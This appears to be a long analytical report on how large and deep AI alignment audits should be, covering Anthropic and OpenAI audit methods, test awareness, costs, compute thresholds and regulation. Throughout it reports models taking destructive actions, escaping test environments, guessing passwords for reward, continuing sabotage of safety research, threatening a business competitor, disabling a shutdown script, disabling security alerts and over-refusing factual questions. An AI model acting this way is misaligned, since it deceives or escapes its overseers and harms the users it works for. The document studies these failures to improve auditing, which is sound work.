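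With 1,000 sessions, an auditor using Petri could run 1,000 scenarios once each. If only five of them gave the model an opportunity to cover up a mistake, the auditor would get five chances to see a cover-up. With Bloom, the auditor could use all 1,000 sessions to test for cover-ups, but would learn little about anything else. Petri is therefore more useful for discovering that a problem exists, and Bloom for measuring it. Petri's breadth still depends on its scenarios, as AuditBench showed when Petri transcripts helped with some planted behaviours but were a hindrance with others.

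Anthropic followed the same sequence with Mythos Preview. Once it knew about the reckless actions, it built two narrower tests. In one, the model takes over a half-finished task under time pressure, with nobody to consult and a destructive shortcut available. The final version of Mythos Preview took a destructive action in 0.3% of these tests and was ineffective in another 0.5%, for example because it gave up without looking for a safe alternative.

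For the other test, Anthropic took real coding sessions in which either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and had each model continue. Mythos Preview was less destructive overall, but how much less depended heavily on which model's sessions were used. Replays like these are realistic, but a model whose own sessions are left out can look safer than an equally destructive one, because the test contains only other models' mistakes. Using sessions from both models, as Anthropic did, reduces this bias.

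Between these extremes, Anthropic tested how well the model followed its constitution, the document in which the company sets out how Claude should behave. Researchers picked 40 areas where the constitution gives specific guidance, and an investigator agent held about 25 conversations on each. This is enough to reveal a common problem in an area, but the zero-failure bound for 25 clean conversations is only about 11%. (The quick formula, 3/*n*, gives 12%, but it is less accurate for small samples.)

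### What changed by September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes an automated audit nearly twice the size of the earlier one. It comprised about 4,100 sessions from about 2,100 scenarios, which would lower the zero-failure bound from 0.13% to 0.07%. It is unclear whether experts also spent more time, because Anthropic put their effort at "many person-days" for this model and many hundreds of hours for Mythos Preview, which could be similar amounts.

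The company was also more specific about what the audit covered poorly. It listed seven weaknesses:

- simulated scenarios that may not unfold as real ones would;
- flaws in the isolated test computers that could reveal the test;
- very long tasks;
- several models working together;
- languages other than English;
- subtle misbehaviour after a user has broken through the model's safeguards;
- tasks that are impossible unless the model breaks out of its test environment.

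During cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's models gained access to real systems outside the tests. Anthropic reports that external evaluators caught these incidents and its internal evaluations did not. It responded by adding scenarios and scores for attempts to escape from a test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it also extended its monitoring and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The riskiest stayed paused until someone could review them by hand, the most labour-intensive form of inspection.

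In its Risk Report of 14 August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents. On Anthropic's own automated audit, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 but slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, so those scores alone would have given an auditor little reason to expect a change in the rating.

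Early in the training of Mythos 5.1, researchers reading transcripts noticed that some tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password. Training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords. Anthropic then built a separate test from other computer tasks of this kind, and every released Claude model it tested tried to get past the login in every run. A single test in this setting could therefore have found the behaviour, which thousands of sessions without a login screen would have missed.

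Anthropic then inspected all the computer-use environments in its training mix. About half of them rewarded cheating or made it possible. Earlier checks had missed this partly because the company had used older, less capable models to look for loopholes and had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. It has since found that weaker models find more of the loopholes when given much more computation and better instructions.

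### When the model suspects a test

An auditor can measure evaluation awareness by looking for comments about being tested, by asking the model directly, or by examining its internal activity (white-box analysis). The resulting estimates differ widely. White-box analysis suggested that Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. If it behaved well in all of those transcripts and they were otherwise typical, about 1,630 of the 2,300 sessions would still be informative. The upper bound on the failure rate, given no observed failures, would then rise only from 0.13% to 0.18%.

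The effect would be larger if the model's suspicions were concentrated in the most serious scenarios, and there is some sign that they were. The model explicitly mentioned being tested mostly in the most extreme scenarios, such as one in which a more powerful AI had stolen it, or in scenarios meant to be recognisable as tests. If so, an auditor could have a good bound on everyday dishonesty but almost no evidence about sabotage.

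External testers found that a model may be able to recognise a test even if it doesn't say so. Without prompting, an early version of Mythos Preview mentioned that it might be in a test 12% of the time, and Opus 4.6 never did. But when the testers asked the models to distinguish real use from imitations, Mythos Preview was right 78% of the time and Opus 4.6 76%. The testers had seen no attempts to sabotage safety research in their unprompted tests, and they warned readers to interpret this result cautiously because the models could probably recognise the tests.

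Later models have not made this easier. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned far more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that it seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, though the effects on its behaviour had been modest. With Mythos 5.1, an investigator agent read transcripts that monitoring had already flagged, along with descriptions of the model's internal activity. In some of the transcripts where the model seemed to recognise a test, it behaved well, but in others it took an unauthorised action anyway.

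OpenAI has evidence that tests can still rank models correctly. Among models that reasoned a lot about the test itself, those with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. A developer can use that result to choose between two versions of a model, but not to estimate how often the better one will misbehave.

A model could also deliberately misbehave too rarely for an audit to notice. To test whether Mythos 5.1 could do this, Anthropic asked it to perform a harmless action 1% of the time. Without a source of randomness or a procedure for creating one, the model never performed the action in 4,000 attempts. With such help, it performed the action, but less than 1% of the time. At least for now, this strategy seems hard for a model to carry out unaided.

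### OpenAI's three kinds of measurement

OpenAI measures alignment through fixed tests, observation of models at work, and adversarial auditing. Fixed tests cover known failures, such as misleading users or carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents, and let the company compare successive models. They become less informative as models get better at recognising artificial situations.

Observation covers a wider range of tasks, including some that nobody would have thought to test. In one case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted the instruction as covering them. However, rare failures can take a long time to appear, monitors can miss them, and OpenAI's researchers use models differently from its customers. Safeguards that block an action also prevent the company from seeing what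 the model would have done next.

OpenAI removes identifying details from real conversations, then has different models continue the same ones. For agents, another language model imitates the tools' responses, using a copy of the original code and the recorded session. This makes comparisons fairer, but mistakes in the imitation can still reveal to a model that it is being tested.

Adversarial auditing is used to find failures that are too rare to turn up in ordinary use or too dangerous to wait for. Auditor agents change the task or its environment, observe the model's response, and adapt their next attempt. These agents have found models removing checks that blocked the models' progress and trying to leave a restricted environment to recover lost data. As with other adaptive searches, the number of failures found does not measure how common those failures are in use.

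Anthropic's process has the same parts, and at both companies the work that discovers failures supplies the material for the work that measures them. But OpenAI's post gives no figures for how it divides its effort among the three parts, so readers cannot tell whether the two companies divide their effort in similar proportions. OpenAI plans to make adversarial auditing a core source of evidence in its safety cases, the structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

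### What outsiders add

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal alignment tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, in up to 70% of cases on one test. Testers from another company can test scenarios the developer didn't think of. But these models were already public, so the exercise could not have changed the decision to release them.

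External testers worked with unreleased versions of Mythos Preview. Some gave the model a record in which it appeared to have already begun undermining safety research, then checked whether it would continue. The earlier version continued in 12% of cases and the later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its written reasoning did not match its output. The testers had found a specific weakness in a model that had improved on most of Anthropic's own measures, though a real user might never create such a situation.

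Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, had Mythos Preview compete with other Claude models at running vending machines. The model made one competitor dependent on it for supplies, then tried to dictate that competitor's prices by threatening to cut off the supplies. Anthropic valued this result because it had done little testing of long tasks in which several models compete. But Andon tested an earlier version, and Anthropic regretted that it could not provide the final one. An external audit can therefore cover a neglected setting and still leave it unclear whether the released model has the same problem.

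Access to information matters as well as access to the model. When METR reviewed one part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, its evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR and an internal team at Anthropic also saw unpublished evidence for an earlier pilot report, and both agreed with the company's risk estimate but questioned some of its arguments. Reviewers with this kind of access can check a developer's reasoning without running any tests, which makes sense if they have only a few days with the model, as the UK AI Security Institute did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute also contributes methods, such as a prompt it supplied for Mythos 5.1 that had proved better at getting earlier Claude models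 to control what they wrote in their reasoning.

### What the records leave out

Developers choose what to publish. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic had another of its models, Claude Mythos 5, compare a draft with the company's internal discussions. The review called the draft accurate but listed omissions, including two more observations from outside partners and a gap in the audit's coverage of rare but serious behaviours. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' permission to describe the observations, and that it considered both less concerning than the incident it had reported. On the gap, it said that some behaviours are too rare to measure in any feasible number of sessions, and that this is a permanent limit of behavioural tests. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this exchange, but the reviewer was its own model, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

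Outside readers must rely on the documents. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that system card with others from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, not whether the models are safe. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* calls the August report mildly reassuring, provided that Anthropic did not leave out the worst of what it knew.

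Records omit problems that nobody detected, and even a deliberate search can miss some. After the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three cases. The office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could confirm that there were no others. Anthropic has since described four incidents on real systems. Its search had missed one set of transcripts, which was discovered while staff were preparing material for METR.

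In one of thousands of trials run by one of Anthropic's external testers, Fable 5.1 used a compiler, a program that turns code into runnable software, to read files outside its test environment. When the tester searched its older records, it discovered that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation without the tester noticing. Anthropic considered the incident minor, but an auditor could miss a serious one in the same way.

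The records also cannot show how much an additional hour or session adds to an audit's findings, because no developer has reported auditing the same model at several levels of effort. Anthropic nearly doubled its sessions between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, but it also changed the target, the investigator and many of the scenarios, so any of these changes could explain a difference in the findings.

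Developers could use transcripts they already have to estimate whether more sessions would produce new findings. Anthropic could draw random samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 sessions from its 4,100 and count how many of the audit's findings appear in each. If nearly all of them appeared in the sample of 500, more sessions of the same kind would probably add little, and the company could spend the money on longer tasks or new settings instead. If many findings each appeared in only one of the 4,100 sessions, the Good–Turing estimate would suggest that more sessions of the same kind would produce new ones.

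## Rules and costs: how the budget should grow with model size and stakes

A developer can let an audit budget grow with a model's parameter count, training computation, capability or exposure. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network, and training computation is the number of arithmetic operations used to set them. Capability is what the finished model can do. Exposure is the number of times people will use the model, multiplied by the harm one failure would do. The four often rise together, but not always. If a company extends a model from a hundred test partners to a hundred million customers, the model's exposure rises enormously while the other three stay the same.

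### How the cost of each method responds

Parameter count matters most for white-box work. A forward pass takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, and a backward pass takes about twice as many. Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as four forward passes, however many components the model has. Exhaustive patching takes one forward pass per component. The table compares Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, with Llama 3.1 70B, which has 5,120.

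| Work on one pair of prompts | Forward passes, 8B | Forward passes, 70B | Growth in total computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | about 4 | about 4 | about 9 times |
| Patching every head | 1,024 | 5,120 | about 44 times |
| Patching every pair of heads | about 524,000 | about 13.1 million | about 220 times |

Triage saves more computation in a larger model. Patching every head takes about 256 times as much computation as attribution in the small model and 1,280 times as much in the large one.

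The parameter count can also mislead, because some models use only part of the network for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for example, stores 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token. A pass through it takes about as much compute as one through a far smaller model, but an auditor has many more components to examine.

The amount of behavioural testing needed depends more on what the model can access than on its size. Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot on ten topics with three kinds of user, and wants 300 sessions without a failure in each of the 30 combinations, enough to put each failure rate below 1%. That takes 9,000 sessions. If the developer then gives the same model, unchanged, six tools, and misconduct may depend on which two are available together, there are 15 pairs of tools to test and the total rises to 135,000 sessions.

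Capability affects the budget in two ways, because a more capable model can do more harm and may also be harder to catch. In the earlier example of the economic rule, the audit was worth continuing for about 60 hours, and ten times the harm added only 46. If λ halves instead, because the behaviour is better hidden, the audit is worth continuing for 92 hours. As λ keeps falling, the figure peaks at about 147 hours and then drops. It reaches zero at a twentieth of the original λ, because even the first hour averts no more harm than it costs. An auditor who followed the economic rule mechanically would therefore stop looking for the best-hidden problems. When λ is that low, the money should go into a better method.

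### A billion uses

Suppose people will use a model a billion times, and the developer wants to show with 95% confidence that the expected number of serious failures is at most one. The failure rate must then be at most one in a billion, and by the zero-failure bound, showing this takes about three billion trials without a failure. More generally, showing that the expected number of failures over *N* uses is at most *F* takes about 3*N*/*F* such trials.

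Even three billion trials would give only a modest guarantee. If the failure rate were exactly one in a billion, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses would be 1 − 1/e, or 63%. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor would need about 58 billion clean trials.

Better elicitation can reduce the number of trials needed. If the auditor's scenarios make the failure 1,000 times as common as in ordinary use, three million clean trials are enough. But the auditor has to justify the factor of 1,000, because if the true factor is only 10, the same three million trials are consistent with as many as 100 failures in a billion uses.

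Limits on use reduce exposure. If the developer allows the model to make payments in only 1% of uses, a payment failure has 10 million chances to occur, and the auditor needs 30 million trials without a failure, or 30,000 if the scenarios really are 1,000 times as likely to provoke one. Capping the size of each payment also reduces the harm per failure.

Continued monitoring lets the evidence grow with the exposure. After 1,000 monitored uses without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%, so the next 1,000 uses should bring at most three failures. A developer who doubles the total number of uses after each failure-free stage will pass a billion after 20 doublings. This approach suits failures that society can tolerate a few times, but not catastrophic ones, because the first failure happens to real people.

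Large developers can already observe at this scale. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by the company's AI agents, or over 21,000 in total. A second system, which examines some records afterwards, flags one or two cases in every 1,000. At that rate, a billion records would yield at least a million cases, far more than people could read, so observation needs triage too. A blocked decision is not necessarily a serious failure, and neither figure includes what the monitors missed.

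### The price of each further discovery

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed test runs totalling more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines can find the same faults in half the time, but that each additional vulnerability takes exponentially more effort.

A simple model makes both results plausible. Suppose a system has three types of failure with rates between one in 100 and one in 1,000, three more between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and so on. Several thousand random trials will find most of the first three. Finding the next three takes about ten times as many trials, and finding the three after that takes about ten times as many again. Each new discovery therefore requires roughly doubling the total number of trials. Using more machines shortens the time this takes but doesn't reduce the number of trials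 needed.

Whether the result transfers to AI audits depends on how the auditor searches. It probably applies to repeated sessions with a fixed set of scenarios, which resemble random trials. Guiding the search may not be enough to avoid it, since Böhme and Falk used fuzzers that already learned from earlier results which inputs to vary next. But an investigator agent can reason from one symptom to its cause, and one cause may explain dozens of symptoms, as with the model that exploited 52 reward-model mistakes. The simple model doesn't account for this. Some behaviours also appear immediately in the right setting and never elsewhere, like the attempts to get past a login screen.

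If the curve applies to AI models, a new tool or setting may start a new curve, with easy discoveries at the beginning. The first half of the result is more directly useful, because an auditor whose time with a model falls from 16 days to eight can make up for it by running twice as many agents in parallel, provided the developer raises the cap on queries.

### What evaluations cost

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for tests of AI systems up to April 2026. Most of these tests measure ability rather than hidden misbehaviour, but auditing an AI agent involves similar long sessions.

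| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent on 50 software problems | $4–1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent on a set of general assistant tasks | $7.80–2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent on 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent replicating 20 research papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine tests, once each | about $40,000 |

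The leaderboard's $40,000 paid for 21,730 attempts, or about $1.84 each. At that price, the three billion trials of the earlier example would cost $5.5 billion. Short chat exchanges are much cheaper. At the rates Hugging Face quotes, three billion exchanges with 1,000 tokens in and 500 out would cost about $900,000 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and about $158 million for Claude Opus 4.1, both older models. A judge model to read the answers would cost extra. A large company could therefore afford to meet the billion-use target for a cheap chatbot, but not for an agent that works through long tasks.

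The wide ranges in the table come partly from the software around the model. In one comparison, costs for identical tasks varied by a factor of 33 between agent set-ups. Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. On one set of web tasks, an agent that cost $1,577 succeeded 40% of the time, while another that cost $171 succeeded 42% of the time.

Repeating tests multiplies these costs. An agent's success rate on a customer-service test can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it has to succeed on all eight runs. Running every combination on the leaderboard eight times would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

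Researchers can cut the computation for one well-known set of fixed-question tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank models in nearly the same order. For tests of agents, the best general method cuts computation by a factor of 2 to 3.5, and no general method exists for tests that involve training a model. Auditors should be careful even with the larger reductions, because a shortened test keeps the questions that best distinguish models. A question that could reveal a rare failure may not distinguish models until that failure occurs, so the shortened test may omit it. If no failures occur, running 100 times fewer trials also makes the upper bound on the failure rate about 100 times higher.

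Automation is changing which resource runs short. Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system to search for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and match everything found by the hundreds of outsiders in its reward programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October 2026, after a comparison on the company's biological-weapons safeguards. Such a system replaces expert hours with computation, which helps a developer more than an outside tester. Axios reported in July that soaring computing costs were squeezing independent researchers. Hugging Face notes that academic groups and public safety institutes now run out of money before they run out of technical options. It suggests publishing full test records in a shared format so that several groups don't each pay for the same runs.

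### Training computation as a trigger

Regulators like to base thresholds on training computation because a developer can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. Figures Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 show how much such a threshold can miss.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) replies to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that companies pace their work partly by pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and use tools. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations. Some of those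 models advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) points out that the figure includes the later stages of training. A commenter on that post adds that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and that relying on it left the Hugging Face break-in outside the scope of regulation. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to cover more Claude models than competitors' models, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently.

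Loss is no better as a measure of capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's comparison of loss with a combined index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137. A rule that assigned the deepest audits to the models with the lowest loss would have given GPT-4.5 a deeper audit than the more capable o3.

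Size is also a poor guide to how a model behaves. In the same comparison, Anthropic's larger models had lower misalignment scores in its automated audits, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 down to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Larger models may be better behaved, or they may more often recognise a test, as Kaplan cautions. Either way, a larger model could still need a larger audit, because it can do more harm if something is wrong with it.

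The case for counting all the computation that a developer spends on research is stronger. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replies that a company with more productive researchers will also buy more computing power for their experiments. He estimates that counting this separately brings AI's share below half. Total research computation might therefore help regulators choose which developers to watch, but an auditor still couldn't use it to decide which model to examine or for how long.

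A computation threshold works best when it is set low and used only to decide which models to audit. If a threshold of 10^25 catches a few harmless models, the result is some short audits, whereas a threshold set too high can exempt a dangerous model altogether. A model's tested capabilities and its exposure are better guides to how large its audit should be. Kaplan recommends a similar mix of measures, including capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and auditors based inside the company.

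### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, already works partly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that figure, using criteria that include parameters, test results and the number of users.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter asks for assessment in proportion to the risk. Developers run lighter tests at chosen points, such as when training reaches a given amount of computation or access is widened, and more rigorous tests for the full assessment. The chapter also asks them to bring in qualified outside evaluators and give them adequate access, computing power and time, unless the model is similar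 to one already shown to be safe or the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator without success. How much time is "adequate" is left to judgement, which is a weakness given how little time outside testers now get.

Companies' own policies can go into more detail. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. It commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. More capable models also need a stronger argument that they are safe. While sabotage by a model is only just plausible, that argument may rest largely on what the model cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need monitoring and evidence about the model's propensities.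 The policy does not specify how many sessions or expert hours an audit must take.

It is more specific about outside review, which it requires when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not properly judge the conclusions. A reviewer then receives the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review in other cases.

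A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses a threshold for automated AI research. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If effective computation normally grows ninefold in a year, it would then grow 81-fold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet it. Both statements can be true, but the policy ties the duty of review to a model, so it is unclear whether the company-wide finding meets the first condition.

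The policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer commits the company to reducing its models' risk to an acceptable level whatever competitors do, as earlier versions did. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that this abandons the promise to slow down or stop if the company cannot provide enough assurance. This matters for an audit budget because a finding is less useful if the developer has not said in advance what it would do about it.

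*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes assurance levels that would make an audit's depth explicit. They range from audits of limited duration to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. Publishing the level would help readers interpret a clean result, because finding nothing in a two-week audit that relies on the company's unverified records is much weaker evidence than finding nothing after a year of checking them independently. The required level could also rise with the stakes, so a model given new tools or many more users would need a higher one even if its weights had not changed.

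### A fixed minimum or a budget set by risk

Setting the budget by risk follows from the marginal-value rule and wastes less effort on harmless models. But the developer usually estimates the risk, pays for the audit and wants to release the model. Suppose a high rating leads to an audit with a 95% chance of finding a certain problem, and a low rating leads to an audit one tenth as long. By the exponential formula, the shorter audit has only a 26% chance of finding it. Underrating the risk saves the developer time and money, and makes the audit less likely to find evidence that the rating was wrong.

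An honest but hopeful estimate has the same effect. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewers agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement shows that informed people can rate the same models differently, which matters when the amount of scrutiny depends on a threshold, though a single case doesn't prove bias.

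An AI developer could partly remedy this by following the financial auditor in the earlier example, who assumed the maximum inherent risk. The developer would start from the highest plausible rating and have to justify each reduction to someone outside the company.

A fixed minimum is easier to check because it doesn't depend on the rating, but a developer could meet a minimum number of sessions by running many variants of a few scenarios, which would add little evidence. Setting the minimum as a share of the training cost has other faults. Hugging Face puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. One per cent of that would buy roughly 270,000 to 540,000 agent attempts at $1.84 each. Even if none of these failed, the developer could still expect up to 11,000 failures in a billion uses with the smaller budget and 5,500 with the larger. The minimum would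 also shrink whenever better algorithms made training cheaper, even if the resulting model was more capable.

A share of all research computation would be steadier. Infobae reports that in one week of July 2026, 6% of the computation Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. That total includes interpretability and alignment research, so audits received less than 6%, and a single week may not be typical. Publishing the figure regularly would at least let people see whether safety work was keeping pace with other research and development.

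The most useful minimum would probably set requirements that are hard to meet with little effort: a number of working days for outside testers, coverage of every tool the released model will have, and a required probability of detecting planted behaviours that the audit team has not seen before. Risk would then determine how much auditing to add above that minimum. This would protect against a risk rating that is too low without requiring the same audit of every model, though small developers would need a lighter version or help with the cost.

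Someone other than the developer could also set the rating. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for laws under which government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release. A regulator has less reason than the developer to underrate the risk but also knows less about the model. Amodei's proposal addresses this lack of knowledge by placing evaluators inside the companies with access like that of employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host several such teams. Their independence will depend partly on who pays them, and an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses alternatives to payment by the company under audit.

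## Why auditors disagree about breadth and depth

Two auditors with the same budget and target model may spend that budget very differently. One might run thousands of short tests, while the other spends weeks on a single odd answer. Researchers defended both approaches, and some in between, in a series of essays in 2025.

### Broad searches and many imperfect checks

The case for breadth is that nobody knows in advance which misbehaviour to look for. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), which introduced the automated auditing tool of the same name, warns that researchers who can test only a handful of behaviours will probably miss much of what matters. Running the first release's 111 seed instructions with each of five auditor models produced 555 transcripts for each of 14 target models. Speed is another argument for breadth. Anthropic's researchers had once spent more than an afternoon building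 a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, and they rebuilt it with Petri in about 15 minutes. They value the tool partly for showing where a targeted investigation would be worth the effort, and they don't offer it as a substitute for careful human review.

*Putting up Bumpers*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic researcher Samuel Bowman, argues for using a range of methods. Bowman hopes that about half a dozen largely independent checks can keep a developer on course, as bumpers keep a bowling ball out of the gutter. The checks include interpretability audits, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring after release. If one finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the approximate cause, returns to an earlier point in training, changes the process and tries again. Bowman considers no single check reliable enough on its own, but expects that no model of roughly human-expert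 ability could evade them all.

That hope depends on the checks failing independently. Suppose each of six checks misses half of all misaligned models. If the failures are independent, only 1.6% of misaligned models will get past all six. But suppose a tenth of misaligned models share a trait that defeats every check, such as an ability to recognise any test. If each check still misses half of misaligned models overall, and the remaining failures are independent, about 11% will get past all six. Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that the success of layered defences depends on how far their failures are correlated.

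Bowman concedes that this plan largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. He also warns that repeated attempts may select for a model that evades the checks. The size of this risk depends on how often training produces a misaligned model. Suppose the checks catch 95% of misaligned models and never flag an aligned one. If one training attempt in ten produces a misaligned model, the first model to pass will be misaligned about 0.6% of the time. If nine in ten do, the figure is 31%. A developer whose tenth attempt passes should therefore be less reassured than one whose first attempt passes, because nine failures suggest that misalignment is common.

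### Close study and measured usefulness

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends depth in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which aims for a full understanding of how neural networks work. Gao compares weaker methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs, where each message gives only a little information. Full understanding is more like using a debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program directly and can expose many wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects understanding to help most when a model's outward behaviour fits several explanations, as it would if the model were only pretending to share its developers' aims. People who know why a safety method works can also better foresee when it will stop working.

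Researchers can now explain some model behaviours with fewer components, but they are still far from doing this in the models that auditors have to examine. In 2022, researchers explained how a small model completes sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica in terms of more than two dozen attention heads. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a head has 64 channels), but in models it had trained to be easier to interpret. Gao thinks similar work could lead to an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

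One reply to Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable, because being certain of any answer about a model would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. Another reply defends the goal, arguing that simpler methods can achieve less, even at their best. Developers who use a warning signal to improve a model also give the model an incentive to hide that signal.

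Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, explains why their team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team now chooses methods by how much they measurably help with a "proxy task", a test on which success would be evidence of progress towards a real safety goal. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to learn within two weeks whether a direction is promising. Nanda and colleagues still consider reverse-engineering one of several approaches worth trying, but want to judge it by its results on the same kind of task.

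Their investigation of a model that resisted shutdown shows how this works. In a test where Gemini 2.5 Pro had to solve mathematics problems and was warned of a shutdown before the last one, it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that the conflict between finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown confused it. When the researchers added an instruction that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they stopped without examining its internal activity. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted despite this instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

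### Should auditing advance by benchmark scores?

*Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposed that auditing researchers should see their job as building tools that raise the success rate of investigator agents on standard test models. Sam Marks, who works at Anthropic, contrasted auditing with network architecture design, where researchers agree that better text prediction is progress. He argued that without such a measure, a few prominent people decide what is promising, and researchers cannot tell whether a project is working.

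Marks did not think his measure was ready to use. Open-ended audits then had only one high-quality test, the game with the hidden objective, and he feared that researchers would develop tools that worked only on planted behaviours. He suggested also testing auditors on released models whose natural faults had since become known, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy.

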